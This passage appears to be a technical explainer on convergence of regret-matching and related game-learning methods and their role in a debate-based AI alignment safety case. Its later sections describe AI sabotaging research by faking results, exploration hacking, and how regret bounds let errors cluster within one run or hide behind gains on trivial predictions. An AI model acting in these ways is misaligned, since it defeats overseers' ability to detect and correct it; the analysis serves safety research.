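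The negative half of the result rules out stability at a mixed equilibrium, but doesn't by itself rule out convergence. At a mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent between at least two actions, so a noisy observation can shift the strategy between them. The proof takes a neighbourhood so small that one noisy step can leave it, but doesn't show that play never returns and converges. The theorem on sampled actions by Muthukumar and colleagues does rule out convergence with probability 1, but only for certain learners in games where each player has two actions.

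Both instability results depend on the players using plain FTRL. Optimistic FTRL reaches mixed equilibria in harmonic games when players see exact losses. With noisy feedback, adding a pull towards a reference strategy can bring players to a mixed equilibrium in zero-sum games, though more slowly.

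## Where have these guarantees been tested or relied on?

Programs that solve poker-like games have relied on the average-iterate theorem for almost two decades. The theorem is harder to use when the strategy is a neural network. One published argument for the safety of an AI system depends on the final strategy itself being near equilibrium.

### Regret matching in game solvers

Most of these programs use *regret matching* (RM), which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. It has no step size. The player keeps a running total r[i] for each action i, and in round t adds

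gₜ[i] = ⟨ℓₜ, xₜ⟩ − ℓₜ[i],

which is how much less that action would have lost than the player's own strategy. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total and never chooses one whose total is negative. (If no total is positive, any strategy will do.)

*Regret matching⁺* (RM⁺), which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, also resets negative totals to zero after every round. Suppose action A has a loss of 0 and action B a loss of 1 for 100 rounds, and then the losses swap. Both learners start with an even mixture and play only A from round 2. At the swap, A's total is 0.5 under either rule, but B's total is −99.5 under RM and 0 under RM⁺. RM therefore plays A for 100 more rounds, losing 1 each time, before it returns to an even mixture, whereas RM⁺ puts two-thirds of its probability on B after one round.

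The usual regret bound is the same for RM and RM⁺. Since ⟨gₜ, xₜ⟩ = 0, the update gₜ is at right angles to xₜ, and therefore to the vector of positive totals, which points in the same direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of that vector grows by at most ‖gₜ‖² per round, which is at most d for d actions. After T rounds, no total can exceed √(dT), so neither can the regret. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this gives a bound of 316, which is worse than the 107 for MWU. Yet *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) reports that the regret-matching family is by far the most effective in practice, and that RM⁺ converges much faster than RM. The forgetting described earlier is a plausible reason for RM⁺'s faster convergence.

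In games with many moves, solvers use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. It runs a separate regret matcher at each decision point. Different decision points can have very different stakes, so one step size might be too large for some and too small for others. Regret matching avoids this problem because it is *scale-invariant*, meaning that multiplying all the losses by 10 multiplies all the regret totals by 10 and leaves the strategy unchanged.

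In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a CFR method to solve heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker. But the theory covers only the average strategy. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, recall that CFR's current strategy diverges in rock-paper-scissors and that RM⁺ fails to converge in some games with three actions per player. They also note that using the average requires the solver to store and update a second copy of the strategy.

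### When one player's regret is too good

RM⁺ resembles gradient descent with a step size that depends on the length of the vector of totals. Adding (1, −1) to totals of (100, 100) raises the first action's probability from 0.5 to 0.505, while adding it to totals of (1, 1) raises that probability from 0.5 to 1.

Predictive RM⁺ (PRM⁺) adds a guess at the next update before choosing a strategy, much as OMWU counts the latest loss twice. It is the fastest variant on most benchmark games, though not on some based on poker. Zhang and colleagues trace its main weakness to the vector of totals, which can get shorter and so make the steps larger. They illustrate this with a game that Gabriele Farina and colleagues studied in 2023.

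| Row player's gain | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the row player plays the three rows with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, and the column player plays the three columns with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4. Under PRM⁺, one player's regret becomes negative, meaning that player does better than any fixed action would have. But their strategy now changes abruptly between rounds, and the opponent predicts the next round poorly. The two regrets can't sum to less than zero, so the opponent's regret must be at least the absolute value of the first player's.

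In numerical runs on this game, the gap of PRM⁺'s average strategy pair shrinks only like 1/√T, while older methods such as optimistic mirror descent have a guaranteed rate of 1/T.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, IREG-PRM⁺, never lets the vector shrink. Each round has three steps.

1. The player starts with a vector of non-negative totals of length N. A trial strategy is proportional to these totals.
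2. The player adds the payoffs that each action would earn against the opponent's trial strategy. They then shift all entries by the same amount, so that the positive entries again have length N, and play in proportion to those entries.
3. The player sees the payoffs against the strategy the opponent really played. They add the error in the guess, measured relative to its average under their own strategy, and reset negative totals to zero.

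The correction in step 3 is at right angles to the positive entries, as in the regret proof above, so N never decreases, and it grows only when the guess was wrong.

IREG-PRM⁺ has an average-iterate rate of 1/T and a best-iterate rate of 1/√T, without parameter tuning. On benchmark games it matches or beats PRM⁺. An earlier fix by Farina and colleagues also reached 1/T, but it forced the strategies to change smoothly and was slower in practice. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of OGDA that adapts its step size to the errors in its guesses, and it performed about as well as IREG-PRM⁺ in most games. This suggests that the adaptive step size matters more than the rule for turning regrets into probabilities.

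### Why the last iterate of IREG-PRM⁺ converges

In these experiments the last iterate often converged much faster than the average, and on matrix games it converged at a linear rate. Zhang and colleagues did not explain this. In September 2026, Li and Huang showed that it happens because the lengths of the two players' vectors stop growing.

1. The squared length of a player's vector rises by at most a constant times the squared distance between the opponent's trial strategy and the strategy the opponent played.
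2. An RVU-type inequality bounds each player's regret by the length of their vector minus a term for these distances. Adding the two players' inequalities, as for OMWU, shows that the squared distances over all rounds add up to at most a constant times the sum of the two lengths.
3. The squares of the lengths are therefore at most a constant times the lengths themselves, plus another constant. This can't hold for very large lengths, so both must level off.

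The step size is one divided by the length, so it settles at a positive value. Li and Huang then prove that in every zero-sum matrix game the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium, even if the game has many.

The linear rate requires additional conditions. If the equilibrium is unique, play that comes close enough to it settles on a fixed set of actions after one round. From then on, the method behaves like a fixed-step method on the smaller game with only those actions. It converges linearly if the final step size times the largest singular value of the smaller game's payoff table (after subtracting the value of the game) is below 1. The largest singular value measures how strongly one player's strategy can affect the other's payoffs.

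Li and Huang ran the method on 216 random games. They could determine the limit precisely enough to check this condition in 184 of them, and all 184 satisfied it. The median ratio of the predicted rate to the measured rate was 1.000. The formula applies only once play is close to equilibrium and doesn't bound how long play takes to get there.

The lengths can also be used to monitor progress, because near equilibrium the squared length increases each round by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the gap. In poker, computing the gap exactly requires an expensive search for each player's best reply through the whole game. Li and Huang did this only occasionally and used the length to track the gap in between. They tested this on Kuhn and Leduc poker, two small research versions of the game. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the increase and the gap was 0.998 in Kuhn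 and 0.997 in Leduc. The method needed 126 times fewer searches than checking every round in Kuhn, and 64 times fewer in Leduc. The proof covers only matrix games, so for poker the evidence is experimental.

### Neural networks and preference training

Averaging is simple if the strategy is a table of probabilities, but much harder if it is a neural network, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. For example, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, shows heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ab)). It shows heads 98% of the time with weights (2, 2) or (−2, −2), but only 50% of the time with their average, (0, 0).

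One alternative is to keep every past network and pick one at random before each game, which may mean storing thousands of networks. Another is to train an extra network to imitate the average, which adds errors. Methods whose last iterate converges avoid both problems, which is a common reason for wanting them.

Yixin Liu and colleagues applied this idea to language models with the COMAL algorithm. They treat preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, as a zero-sum game. Two models answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and each model's payoff is the chance that its answer is picked. A model that plays an equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time against any other model.

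The game matters most when preferences form a cycle. Suppose the judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.9. Methods that give each answer a single score can't represent these preferences. A model that always gives A loses 90% of the time to one that always gives C, while a model that picks each answer with equal probability wins half the time against any of the three.

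COMAL repeatedly trains a model in a game regularised towards a reference model, then uses the result as the next reference. Liu and colleagues prove that its last iterate approaches an equilibrium of the original game, although training a real network only approximates the steps in the proof.

COMAL was compared with methods that included DPO, which fits a model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and INPO, which solves the regularised game with a fixed reference. COMAL won more than 60.2% of comparisons against each of the other methods when starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and more than 56.8% when starting from Qwen2.5-7B.

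These figures show that COMAL trains better models than the alternatives, but they don't test convergence to equilibrium. A model can beat five rivals 60% of the time and still lose badly to a sixth. To estimate how far the final model is from equilibrium, one would have to train an opponent specifically to beat it.

### An argument that needs an equilibrium

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out four claims a developer would have to show to argue that an AI system is safe to use for AI research inside a company. Their main worry is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. They propose training it through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a simulated human judge decides who won, and the winner gets the reward.

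1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first claim is about the last iterate, because the developer deploys the final model rather than an average of earlier ones. The average-iterate theorem wouldn't support this claim, even if debate were a two-player zero-sum matrix game.

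Buhl and colleagues suggest diminishing returns from further training and reasonable-looking outputs as signs of convergence. Diminishing returns are a weak sign, because in the slow game described earlier OMWU's gap stayed below 0.01 for about 2,500 rounds before it rose above 0.4.

They also mention that a computer can quickly find equilibria for some games of this type if strategies are stored in a table. They call this weak evidence because their debaters are neural networks. It is also evidence about how easily an equilibrium can be computed, not whether training converges to it. For example, the equilibrium of matching pennies is trivial to compute, but GDA still moves away from it.

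Buhl and colleagues also propose a more direct test, in which the developer freezes one debater, Alice, and continues training the other, Bob, to beat her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob had little to gain by changing alone. The size of the fall estimates Bob's part of the duality gap, but it is too low if training fails to find his best reply. They propose the test mainly to detect *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that training would then reinforce. They say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and they don't consider the whole argument strong with current techniques.

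### What the regret bound adds in deployment

The third claim relies on online learning. The developer evaluates every action in deployment through debate and retrains the system after every k actions. The idea comes from *Low Stakes Alignment*, a 2021 post by Paul Christiano. If the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it. If no single decision can do much damage, the total damage from these lapses is small.

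Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost. With a perfect training objective, Buhl and colleagues put the total shortfall after T decisions, compared with an aligned system, at order ρk√T. If debate leaves an error rate of ε′, the bound becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

With ρ = 1, k = 100, ε′ = 0.001 and constants ignored, the first term is 100,000 after a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a hundred million decisions, it is 0.01 per decision. The second term stays at 0.001 per decision however long the system runs.

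The bound limits the total damage over a long deployment, even if the inputs change unexpectedly, but not the damage at any particular time. Buhl and colleagues imagine a system working in an offline datacentre that the developer resets after a fixed period, such as 12 hours. They argue that sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions within one such run, and that the error rate makes this many unlikely. But an overall error rate of 0.1% across 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each allows 1,000 errors. That is one per run on average, but all 1,000 could fall in the same run without exceeding a limit on the average. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. Frequent retraining during a run would help, but only with errors that the debate catches.

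The regret bound also doesn't show that the debaters stay near equilibrium. This matters because the bound assumes that the training objective is right, and debate gives the right rewards only if the debaters are good enough to expose each other's mistakes. Continued training could move them away from an equilibrium they had reached, as happens with OMWU in the slow game, while both still have low regret. The third claim thus seems to need a last-iterate guarantee that holds throughout deployment.

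Four staff members at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote the safety case, and the institute's research agenda lists related gaps. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the guarantee from online training as an average-case regret bound and warns that "single errors could still occur". It adds that safety results about equilibria hold only if training converges sufficiently, and asks whether some learning rate could guarantee that debate training reaches an honest equilibrium.

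Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors could be disastrous. They hope that in those settings a developer could apply similar checks to several candidate actions before the system takes any of them.

### Can a developer train to low regret and then stop?

Alignment researchers have also debated on an online forum whether low regret during training protects a system after deployment. One participant argued that a system could be safe against changes in its inputs once its regret had reached the bound. Suppose the bound after T questions is √T and each wrong answer has a loss of 1. After a million questions, the bound is 1,000. If the system's regret has already reached 1,000, the next question can add only about 0.0005, whatever that question is.

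The researcher whose training method was under discussion agreed with the arithmetic but considered the plan infeasible, because the developer would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the system could make. Without corrective data, a deployed system could perform arbitrarily badly.

The first participant then pointed out that if the regret is 1,000 below the bound, the system can get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. So the better a system has done in training, the more later errors its bound allows. These errors could come after deployment, when people may be too slow to correct them.

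The other researcher accepted this too, but replied that average performance is enough for some jobs. For example, a developer might use the system to search for failures in a second system. If it does this badly 10% of the time, the developer loses 10% of the tests and can run more. Even if it gave 1,000 bad answers in a row, 1,001 attempts would be enough to get a good one. This defence works for tasks that the developer can easily repeat while training continues, but not for a frozen system that makes a few irreversible decisions.

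*Online guarantees and AI control* gives an extreme example of the problem. A predictor does as well overall as the best human strategy, but it is much better than people at predicting some trivial detail. Its gains on that detail can offset wrong predictions in important cases. If it gains 0.01 points over the human strategy on each of 100,000 trivial predictions, it can get 1,000 important ones completely wrong and still match the human total.

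The post calls this behaviour very unnatural, so the behaviour shows a limit of the guarantee but doesn't predict what real systems will do. The post suggests also comparing the predictor with modified versions of itself, such as one that leaves important decisions to a human. This comparison resembles swap regret. A low-regret guarantee against that modified version would rule out the behaviour, but the post still calls the approach unsatisfying.
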